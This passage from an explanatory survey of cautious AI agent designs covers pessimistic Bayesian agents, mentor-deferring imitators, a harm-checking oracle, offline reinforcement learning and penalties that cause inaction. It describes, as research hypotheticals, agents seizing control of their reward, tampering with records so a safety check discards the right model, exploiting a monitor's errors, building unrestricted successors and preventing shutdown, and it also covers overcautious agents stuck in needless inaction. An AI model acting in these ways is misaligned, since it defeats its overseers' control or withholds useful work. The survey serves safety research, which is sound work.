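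There would be little reason to build an agent that only matched its mentor, since an imitator could do that too. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent will often do better than its mentor. A 99% pessimistic agent can use any regularity that its observations support with at least 99% confidence, and they suspect that people very often miss such regularities. But the 20-bit example required 99.9999995% confidence, and far fewer regularities would meet that threshold. The post concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

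A moderate value of b might still prevent one important failure, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or that it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. The second gives the agent a reason to seize the keyboard. If the agent keeps both hypotheses, the first makes that plan look bad, because the operators wouldn't be satisfied. An agent that averages over the hypotheses might instead try the plan to find out which one is true. In his post, Cohen expects this protection to need much less pessimism than the precedent theorem would need to rule out everyone's death, but he offers this only as an intuition.

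In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any method that doesn't take human values into account could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. But he agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough to make an agent careful. In an earlier design, a robot that had never seen lava became unsure of the lava's value, but the expected value was still zero, so the robot avoided the lava only when it planned in a risk-averse way.

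No one can run the agent in a realistic setting, because the published algorithm evaluates every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, estimating values to within 0.01 takes 44 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm would have to evaluate 8^44 sequences, or about 5 × 10^39, for each kept model. The post suggests an approximation in which a second program takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome for the plan. That search could miss the relevant danger and leave the agent unprotected, so the theorem wouldn't automatically apply to the approximation.

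### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An agent can also apply pessimism to its models of the mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that has no reward to maximise and only tries to act as the mentor would. The imitator keeps a mentor-model if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives that action, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

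Suppose the imitator has kept two models of the worker. One gives a probability of 0.9 that she crosses a patch and 0.1 that she goes around it, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then crosses with probability 0.6, goes around with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If one model instead predicts that she always walks straight ahead and the other that she always avoids paint, the imitator asks at every painted patch and never on bare floor.

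Taking the minimum of the models' probabilities gives a terrible action zero probability if any kept model rules it out, whereas averaging would leave it some probability if even one model predicted it. As long as the imitator keeps the true mentor-model, it is never more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that it always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is now that model's starting weight. If w is 0.5 and α is 0.005, the imitator has at least a 99% chance of never doing anything the mentor would never do.

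They illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits once convinced that the recommendations don't match the right mix of features. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The clients needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests alone.

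The theorem on how often it asks is far less encouraging. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of actions. With two actions and the earlier values of α and w, the limit is 960 million, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every one of its first 960 million steps. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. In the restaurant example, the limit is above 10^50, which suggests that the proof is very loose.

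They also prove that events which are unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator. Unlike most earlier theory, this result doesn't assume that the environment restarts, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. But the bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as its probability under the mentor falls, so the protection is firm only against things the mentor would never do. Over 1,000 steps, with the same two actions and the same α and w, the bound drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the mentor is 1 divided by a number with tens of thousands of digits.

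*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) brings the two designs together. Both need good estimates of uncertainty, so the thesis also develops a faster way to calculate these estimates for one family of statistical models. The new method's running time grows slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of the amount of data.

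### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution without using the worst case. Their agent averages over all its world-models, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent estimates that a novel action could improve its rewards only slightly but could reduce them greatly.

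If even the best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next action. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often but for longer stretches, so the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

In the painted-floor example, suppose the danger hypothesis now predicts a reward of −L forever after the robot touches paint. Crossing is then worth (16 − L)/17, so the robot takes the detour once L is above 16. If paint covered every route, the robot would hand control to a mentor once L reached 33. In effect, the designers have attached a very large penalty to anything new without having to list the dangers.

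The proof measures novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and halts at exactly the present moment. "Halt at the first painted patch" is a short program. At an ordinary moment on bare floor, the shortest one may have to specify the step number. Each program that halts now gives rise to a world-model that matches the past and predicts −L from this moment on. If these models together have probability p, no policy can be worth more than

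1 − (L + 1) × p

This is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1), and a mentor then takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen show that if an event takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. This improves on the 2020 theorem, which guaranteed this only with high probability and required more pessimism when the true world-model had a low starting weight. A larger L also makes the agent wait for more examples. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must trigger the event at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can do so.

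The new agent can also have several mentors, and its performance guarantee includes a rate. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which a mentor would do noticeably better grows roughly as T^(2/3), so these steps become a smaller share of the total. But the full bound includes a term of 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). To protect against a 20-bit event, L must be about a million even if C is zero. The bound then guarantees nothing until the agent has taken about 3 × 10^38 steps.

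The mentors would also be busy for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the proof's schedule, random takeovers alone would leave a mentor in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. Engineers might use a different schedule, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments that measure how much caution would be lost.

No computer can run this agent either. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't achieve anything that its mentors have never managed. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who took control of the original agent might still be unable to stop the successor.

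### A separate check on each action

In all these designs, caution is part of the agent's own policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) puts it in a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes. The program estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. It doesn't have to judge whether the action is otherwise a good idea.

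The problem is like consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees. If the committee goes by the member who predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member could block everything. A check based on the worst prediction must therefore account for how plausible each theory is.

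One version of the check multiplies each world-model's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the harm prediction of the model with the highest product. On the painted floor, "all floor holds" scores 0 and the danger hypothesis scores 1/17, so the check puts the probability of a fall at 100%. If the first hypothesis instead gave every crossing a 10% chance of a fall, it would score 1.6/17, and the check's result would drop to 10%.

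Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate eventually stops understating the true risk, but their proof assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed source and that the models all predict different data. The two floor hypotheses predict the same data until someone touches paint, so the robot can't rely on this result at the first patch.

A second version drops both conditions. It keeps world-models by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, and its estimate is the highest probability of harm among them. If α is below d × w, where w is the true model's starting weight, the estimate never understates the true risk, with probability at least 1 − d. In the painted-floor example, any α up to 1/17 keeps the danger hypothesis, and the check blocks the crossing. Averaging over both hypotheses would give a risk of about 6%, so a check with a 10% threshold would allow the crossing.

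The researchers tested the checks on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. If the reward on any pull was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With α near 0, the second check blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but also kept the agent from earning most of the reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a check that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The agent started with 1,024 equally probable lists, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 100,000, which is well into the overcautious range.

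These results don't favour the worst-case rule, but the experiment suited averaging because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so its starting probabilities were exactly right. In practice, designers would want a worst-case check mainly because they don't trust the starting probabilities.

The threshold for each action also has to be much stricter than the risk people would accept for the whole run. Even a check that used the true probability of harm allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%.

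In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a system of this general kind, which he calls Scientist AI. The system would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a check on other agents. The 2024 paper leaves several problems unsolved. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. The check also needs a way to learn what counts as harm.

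Tampering is one case of that last problem. One world-model may predict when harm happens, while another predicts only when someone records it. The two agree while the records are accurate, so a sufficiently cautious check keeps both. If the first model counts interference with the records as harm, the check can block the first attempt at tampering. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records count as evidence for the second model, and the check may gradually discard the first model, even though it was right.

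## Does pessimism make agents trained on recorded data safer?

Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent can ask a mentor about an action it is unsure of, but many practical agents have nobody to ask. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from recorded data, such as hospital records or a driver's logs, without trying actions out. It tends to overrate actions that are rare in the data, and pessimism is the usual remedy. How much safer this makes the agent depends largely on what the data contain.

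### Why rare actions look better than they are

Like the robot that tried 100 elaborate routes, an agent that picks the option with the highest average over a few trials will often pick one that was just lucky. If a record covers ten trials each of 1,000 options that succeed half the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one option will succeed in all ten. An agent that kept learning while it acted would see the disappointing results and switch, but an agent that learns only from the record never gets those results.

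The error spreads when a task has many steps. Many offline programs estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. They train each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that came next, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The maximum favours inflated estimates, and the estimates most likely to be inflated are those for actions that the record hardly covers. If the warehouse robot's network happens to give driving onto paint a value of 5, every action that leads to the edge of a painted patch will look good too.

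Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate falls short of the best option by at most

min over x of [ (best value − value of x) + (value of x − estimate of x) ] + max over x of (estimate of x − value of x)

The first term is small if the agent has at least one good option that it doesn't badly underrate, but the second is small only if it doesn't badly overrate any option. The robot can underrate 999 bad routes without harm, but if it overrates one of them, it may take that route.

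### Lowering the estimates

One remedy is to rank options by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average probably exceeds. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

average − √( ln(1/d) / 2n )

where n is the number of trials and d is the permitted chance of error. Suppose option A averages 0.60 over 10,000 trials and option B averages 0.70 over 10. With d at 5%, A's bound is about 0.59 and B's is about 0.31, so a pessimist picks A.

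If B's average stayed at 0.70, its bound would overtake A's after 119 trials, but an agent that always picks A never runs those trials. Retraining the agent on its own logs would raise A's bound towards 0.60 and leave B's at 0.31, so it would keep picking A however much of that data it had. If B really is worth 0.70, the agent loses 0.10 on average with every choice.

The bound must also account for the number of options. Among the 1,000 options that succeed half the time, one with ten successes out of ten has a 95% lower bound of 0.61, which is above A's, so even the pessimist would pick it. Dividing the 5% risk of error among all the options lowers that option's bound to about 0.30 and A's to 0.58, so the pessimist picks A.

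A wide range of rewards makes the bound much looser. If a successful crossing of the painted floor scores 1 and a fall scores −100, Hoeffding's formula gives a lower bound of about −38 after ten safe crossings. The robot would need about 15,300 safe crossings before the bound rose above 0, the value of the detour. With a bound designed for rare failures, it would need only 302, because that bound takes into account that every crossing succeeded. A poor choice of bound can keep the robot off the paint long after the evidence justifies crossing.

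Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't count trials. It adds a penalty during training that pushes down the estimates of actions the agent is inclined to take and pushes up the estimates of actions in the record. In its simplest form, each round of training lowers the estimate for action a by

α × ( μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

Here β(a|s) is how often action a was taken in situation s in the record, μ(a|s) is how often the agent's current policy would take it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the worker crossed 1% of the painted patches she met, the robot plans to cross all of them, and α is 0.02. The estimated value of crossing falls by 1.98, from 1 to −0.98, while that of the detour rises from 0 to 0.02, so the robot detours. With α fixed, the penalty is the same whether that 1% comes from three crossings or 30,000. If the worker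 never crossed, the formula makes the penalty infinite.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Romain Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, counts trials, but it changes the policy directly. Where an action appears in the record fewer times than a minimum set by the designers, the agent takes it with the same probability as the recorded policy did. The agent gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those with enough trials.

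If the minimum is 100 trials, the agent picks B about once in 1,000 choices, the same rate as in the record, and otherwise picks A. B would then reach 100 trials after roughly 90,000 more choices, so retraining could eventually correct a mistake about it. But the agent also copies a rare action that ends in a fall. A variant of SPIBB lets the agent take such actions less often than they appear in the record, but never more often.

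SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the recorded one. This is useful in a hospital that already treats its patients well. If the recorded policy is dangerous, the guarantee permits a policy that is about as dangerous.

Buckman and colleagues compare methods that penalise uncertainty with methods that penalise any departure from the recorded policy. Methods that penalise departures behave much like imitation with small adjustments, and may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. Methods that penalise uncertainty work better with mixed records. If someone adds many random actions to a few expert demonstrations, an imitator gets worse, while an agent that penalises uncertainty can still act much like the expert.

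### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can make an agent behave safely even when its reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, many of them on wrong rewards. These rewards were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

In one task, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Each episode ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the hopper fell. The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm that evaluates each policy using a pessimistic estimate of its value consistent with the recorded data. A score of 100 represents expert performance, and the average number of steps is in brackets.

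| Who made the recordings | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained policy | 53.3 (541) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| A random policy | 3.6 (93) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Many policies, at different stages of training | 26.7 (345) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |

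Agents trained with the reversed reward on the partly trained policy's recordings hardly ever fell, although the true reward is higher when the hopper stays upright and moves forward.

Li and colleagues call the cause a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent predicts a bad outcome whenever it leaves the situations in its record. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere, and the agent assigns a value of −1 to anything outside the record. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that leaves the record after 100 steps is worth −0.99^100, or about −0.37, and a policy that never leaves is worth 0. Training therefore favours policies that stay inside the record for as long as possible. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so it can stay inside them only by staying upright.

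Imitation doesn't give the same protection. An imitator copies the next recorded action even when it leads to a point where the recording broke off. The pessimistic agent looks further ahead and avoids that point.

The effect depends on what Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Data have this bias if every policy that stays inside the record and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible on the true reward. One common source is a record in which longer runs are better, as happens when a fall ends the run. Another is a record made entirely by an expert, where a policy can stay inside the record only by acting like the expert.

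Without this bias, the agent needs the right reward. The recordings from many policies show several ways to stay upright, some of them slow. Agents with wrong rewards therefore stayed up for about 900 steps but scored well below the agent with the true reward. In another task, which uses a simulated runner called the half-cheetah, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so a recording's length was unrelated to how well the figure ran. Agents trained on that task with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

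Two features of the experiment make the hopper results look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tuned each agent's degree of pessimism using its score on the true reward, which a designer without that reward couldn't do. They also deleted the moments of falling from the recordings in the runs with wrong rewards, but not in the main runs with the true reward. When they deleted the falls there too, the true-reward agent's score on the random policy's recordings rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage in that row of the table came from the deletion.

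Conservative Q-learning did badly in several of these tests. Trained on recordings of a two-legged walker controlled by a partly trained policy, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward after the researchers deleted the falls from the recordings, so the wrong rewards don't explain the drop.

Li and colleagues also tested safety directly on 16 sets of recordings in which simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They removed every step that had a cost and trained ATAC on the rest with the true reward. The agent stayed within the cost limit on nine sets. The best algorithm designed for safety, chosen separately for each set, stayed within the limit on seven. But on the four sets where the robot had to move in circles, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit.

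### When the record preserves bad habits

The same effect keeps an agent from taking good actions that nobody recorded. If the warehouse worker never fastens a strap, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave it loose even if her employers added a reward for fastening it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in the data can persist this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily remove them. If hospital records never show doctors offering a treatment to one group of patients, an agent trained on those records may not offer it to them either.

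How a recording ends also matters. If the hopper's recordings include the fall and mark it as the end, the agent can treat lying on the ground as a recorded situation where it can remain forever. Falling would then satisfy its survival instinct, so the researchers deleted the falls. In the robot-arm tasks, they instead marked each success as a place where the arm could stay indefinitely, so that reaching the goal counted as survival.

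The designers of the warehouse robot would need the same care. If their recordings omit every fall and end before the robot reaches the pit, pessimism can keep the robot out of the pit even if it has learned the reversed goal. But if they switch off the recorder whenever the robot pauses for a pedestrian, the data will contain no pauses, and pessimism will give the robot a reason to keep moving.

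### Learning which action is cautious

In conservative Q-learning and SPIBB, the cautious choice is to stay close to the recorded data. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could work out for itself which action is cautious in a situation unlike any in its training.

In one experiment, 2,000 networks were trained to predict rewards from the same data, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions were similar for familiar cases but often differed for new ones. The agent then repeatedly drew N of the networks and improved its policy against the k that predicted the lowest reward for it. The most cautious version drew 20 networks and used only the worst, while the average-case version drew 10 and used them all.

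In the first task, the agent looked at a handwritten digit and received a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, which can represent asking for help, always gave a reward of 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothes. The most cautious agent asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, and many of the letters it didn't ask about, such as o and s, looked like digits.

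Those figures come from agents that worked out a separate policy for each picture. When the agent had to find one policy for the whole collection, it asked for help on 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters. In that case, the agent looked for the network with the worst average outcome over the collection, which might still predict a good outcome for a particular picture. Where one mistake could be disastrous, designers would want the agent to consider the worst case for each decision.

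The agent was not told that the eleventh action was safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that training tends to favour small weights. A network can predict a constant reward of 0.25 with weights of zero, so the networks all predict 0.25 for that action in every situation. Here, a preference for simple functions contributes to caution. It could also mislead the agent, because if an action has always earned the same reward in familiar situations, its reward will look certain even in a new situation where the action does harm.

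The second task had no help action. Naming digit a correctly earned a + 1, and naming it wrongly cost (a + 2)/9. With ten equally common digits, a blind guess is worth

0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

whichever digit the agent names. An agent that only compares averages has no reason to prefer one blind guess to another, but naming 9 risks a loss of 1.22 and naming 0 risks only 0.22. The most cautious agents shifted towards the lower digits when they saw clothes.

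In a third task, asking for help earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and lost 1.22 otherwise. When help was available, the cautious agents asked about clothes far more often than the others did. When it wasn't, they never asked and switched to low digits. They were also more cautious with familiar pictures. With help available and a separate policy for each picture, the most cautious agent named 84.1% of ordinary test digits correctly and asked for help on 10.4%, while the average-case agent named 99.3% correctly.

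The researchers then repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and varied the amount of training data. With 10% of the digits, using a harsher worst case increased the agent's requests for help more than it did with all of them. With only 1%, it didn't increase them, because the networks had seen too little to learn that help always earned about the same. This is awkward for safety, since an agent with very little experience most needs to ask for help.

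The last task was a simple driving game. The agent earned 1 point for each space the car moved forward, lost 2 for each space in the ditch, and lost twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When tested with obstacles on the road, the average-case agent almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, because some of their networks had learned that obstacles are bad wherever they are.

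If every network had learned that only obstacles in ditches are bad, planning for the worst of their predictions would not have slowed the car. The agent also had an exact model of how the car would move, and was uncertain only about rewards. The warehouse robot is also uncertain about what will happen on the floor, which this method doesn't yet handle.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

None of this shows that pessimism is the best way to choose from a fixed record. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that rank each option by

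average reward + α / √n

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, a positive α gives an optimistic one, and an α of 0 gives a greedy one, which picks the highest average. One way to compare the rules is by their average regret on the least favourable problem with the same numbers of trials. By this criterion, all three are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too far from 0.

The option with the least data limits how well any rule can do in the worst case. Ten trials can't determine B's value much more precisely than to within about 0.3. The pessimistic agent does worst when it ignores B and B is excellent, while the greedy agent does worst when it chooses B after a lucky run and B is poor. Both can lose roughly the same amount.

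Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that does as well as possible on one problem will do far worse than the best rule on some other problem.

There are still reasons to prefer pessimism. A pessimistic agent does well if the record contains plenty of data on at least one good option, while an optimistic agent needs plenty of data on all the bad options to avoid choosing them. If there are ten options and a random five have plenty of data, the guaranteed upper limit on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two options, the figure is 50%. These upper limits can differ from actual losses, but pessimism also did better in simulations when the recorded policy had mostly taken good actions. Optimism did better when the near-best options had few trials.

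Pessimism is also optimal under a different criterion proposed by Xiao and colleagues. It measures regret on each problem relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, so a rule is penalized little for missing a good option that the record barely covers. That may suit someone worried about accidents better than someone looking for a new treatment.

Buckman and colleagues defend pessimism with a guarantee that holds with high probability for a given record. Let u be the uncertainty about a good policy, U the largest uncertainty about any policy, and p the degree of pessimism, from 0 to 1. If the good policy is the best one, the agent falls short of it by at most

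(1 + p) × u + (1 − p) × U

If u is 0.02 and U is 0.5, the limit is 0.52 without pessimism and 0.04 with full pessimism. This is consistent with the result that all three rules are equally good in the worst case, which includes records that barely cover the best option. The gain in this example depends on a record that covers a good policy well. Buckman and colleagues add that most real tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, so an overrated policy is probably a bad one.

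A learner can instead aim for the smallest average loss, weighting each possible world by its prior probability. Aouali (2026) uses this criterion, called Bayesian suboptimality, for some results in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*. The loss is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the learner's choice. The learner can't change how good the best policy is, so it minimizes the average gap by picking whatever has the highest expected value given the record. Extra pessimism can only lower that expected value.

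The answer then depends on the prior. Suppose each trial of A and B is a success or a failure. If the prior makes every success rate equally likely, B's seven successes in ten trials give it an expected rate of 8/12, or 0.67, and the learner picks B. If the prior instead has a mean of 20% and the weight of ten earlier trials, B's expected rate is (2 + 7)/(10 + 10), or 0.45, and the learner picks A. Buckman and colleagues' claim that good policies are rare works much like this second prior. A designer who trusts such a prior can have the learner pick the option with the higher expected rate, so the case for pessimism again depends on distrust of the prior.

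All these criteria count a missed gain of 0.1 and a harm of 0.1 as equal losses. A designer who thinks a fall is worse than a missed delivery has to reflect that in the rewards or choose another criterion, which is partly an ethical decision.

The choice of rule matters less as data accumulate, because the uncertainty about each action generally shrinks. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, considers only actions that the record supports and ranks them by their estimated value minus a multiple of the uncertainty. Guo notes that this score is a valid lower confidence bound only if the statistical assumptions behind it hold. If A and B both had 10,000 trials, with averages of 0.60 and 0.70, their lower bounds would be about 0.59 and 0.69, and the pessimist would pick B, as the greedy agent does. Collecting that much data would require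 someone to choose B another 9,990 times.

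## When does caution forbid the better action?

An agent that always picks option A because option B has had only ten trials may permanently miss the better option. Similarly, a pessimistic agent that respects precedent leaves the first rescue to its mentor, because it avoids all unprecedented events, whether they are rescues or accidents.

Caution can forbid the better action when the agent's beliefs exaggerate a danger. Even when the beliefs are right, the fault can lie in the decision rule, including the rewards and penalties it uses to compare actions. The designers may also have chosen a fallback that isn't safe in the situation. The cause matters because more data won't correct a bad penalty, and changing the penalty won't make an unsafe fallback safe.

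### A fear that obedience never tests

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, can come to expect bad results from everything except one routine. AIXI gives some starting weight to every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, with no built-in pessimism.

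Leike and Hutter construct what they call the dogmatic prior by adding one world-model to AIXI's ordinary prior. The model is based on a policy π, which can be any policy that a computer could follow. While the agent follows π, the model makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior. After the first departure from π, it predicts zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this model a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

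While the agent obeys, both give the history so far the same probability, P, so the posterior probability of the hell model is

(1/2 × P) / (1/2 × P + ε/2 × P) = 1/(1 + ε)

P cancels, so the fear is as strong after a million obedient steps as it was at the start.

Suppose ε is 0.01, which makes the hell model about 99% probable, and the warehouse robot's dogma is to go round painted patches. With rewards between 0 and 1, the detour is worth 0.3 and crossing is actually worth 0.9. The robot values crossing at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so it takes the detour every time. Any reward above zero after one step onto the paint would refute the hell model, but the robot never takes that step. The chance to learn this doesn't change its choice, because the bound of 0.0099 already includes the highest possible reward forever after a successful test.

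The theorem covers only histories in which the agent expects more than ε from obeying. If fallen shelves block the detour and its value drops to 0.005, the robot has little to lose and may try the paint.

The construction doesn't require π to be safe. Another dogmatic prior would deter the robot just as strongly from slowing down. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, however bad, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly the same reward as that policy in every environment.

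In effect, a dogmatic prior is a simplicity prior written in a language where hell takes very few bits to describe. A program that only predicts eventually recovers from a poor choice of language as it sees more data, but AIXI may never recover, because it generally doesn't learn the value of the actions it avoids.

The fault here is in the agent's belief, because its decision rule is ordinary expected-value maximization. A defender of AIXI could say that nobody would put half the prior weight on an invented hell. Leike and Hutter reply that no one has found a natural choice of language that would settle which priors are reasonable. Some designers want the agent to be fearful. Ebtekar and Cohen's golden handcuffs rely on fear, but a mentor sometimes takes the feared action and the agent sees what happens. Without someone to do that, an obedient robot can't tell a baseless fear from a correct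 one.

### A penalty with nothing to set against it

An agent with accurate beliefs can also do nothing because doing nothing earns the best score. If the designers subtract a point whenever a delivery robot bumps into a shelf and give it no points for deliveries, the robot can't score higher than the 0 it gets by staying parked.

Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They want language models that act for people, for instance by phoning a bank, to respect rules such as business hours. In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored against the group's average. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and provides no training signal. A penalty for bad steps may then be the only difference between their scores. Suppose eight attempts score 0 for failing, and three of them also lose a point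 for a bad step. The average is −0.375, so training makes the other five more likely, including any that avoided mistakes by barely trying.

Li and Shi tested this by training a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. When they penalised steps that produced errors and rewarded nothing, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. When they used any of three kinds of reward without a penalty, the model kept proving theorems in every run. When they combined the penalty with a reward for good steps, the model collapsed in two runs and reached a perfect score in the third. They treat the exact figures as noisy and draw conclusions only from which runs collapsed. Three runs of one model are few, but the collapse under the penalty alone is also what we would expect, since a model that attempts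 nothing makes no errors and so avoids every penalty.

The researchers saw a similar collapse in simulated airline customer service. Under general rules such as "confirm before calling", the model could always comply by not making the risky calls, and it soon stopped making them. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse when the researchers also phased them out early. A correct change requires the lookup anyway, so following the rule moved the task forward.

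When caution forbids the better action, the fault is in the decision rule. Li and Shi defend penalties as long as designers also reward success. They advise penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, rewarding the permitted alternative, and showing the model a few examples of it. In one test, a smaller model carried out tasks by typing commands on a real computer system. With a penalty added to the outcome reward, it broke the rules 0.66 times per task instead of 3.71 and took about 13 productive actions instead of 4. It completed 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a gap well within the variation between runs. Both rates are so low that the penalty might still reduce the completion rate of a more capable model.

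The reward for success also has to be large enough to outweigh the risk of a penalty. If a delivery earns a reward of 1 and each trip has a 2% chance of a bump, the robot does best to stay parked once the penalty for a bump exceeds 50. A penalty of 100 would therefore keep it parked, which would be sensible if the shelves held acid but would make the robot useless if they held towels.

### Penalising every change

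Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise the agent instead for changing what it could achieve later. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the goal that the designers will wish they had specified. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how much of the i-th auxiliary reward the agent could collect after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

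penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the ordinary reward and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, even if something terrible follows.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers one of them to 4, so the penalty is 6/20, or about 0.2 after multiplying by a λ of 0.67. Clearing a blocked aisle might raise one of them to 16, which gets the same penalty because the formula uses absolute differences. If the designers gave the robot a reward of only 0.1 for clearing the aisle, it would leave the aisle blocked.

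Turner and colleagues chose absolute differences so that the penalty covers gains as well as losses. An agent that is about to shut down can achieve more if it prevents the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. They count some passivity as a benefit because a passive agent is easier to correct.

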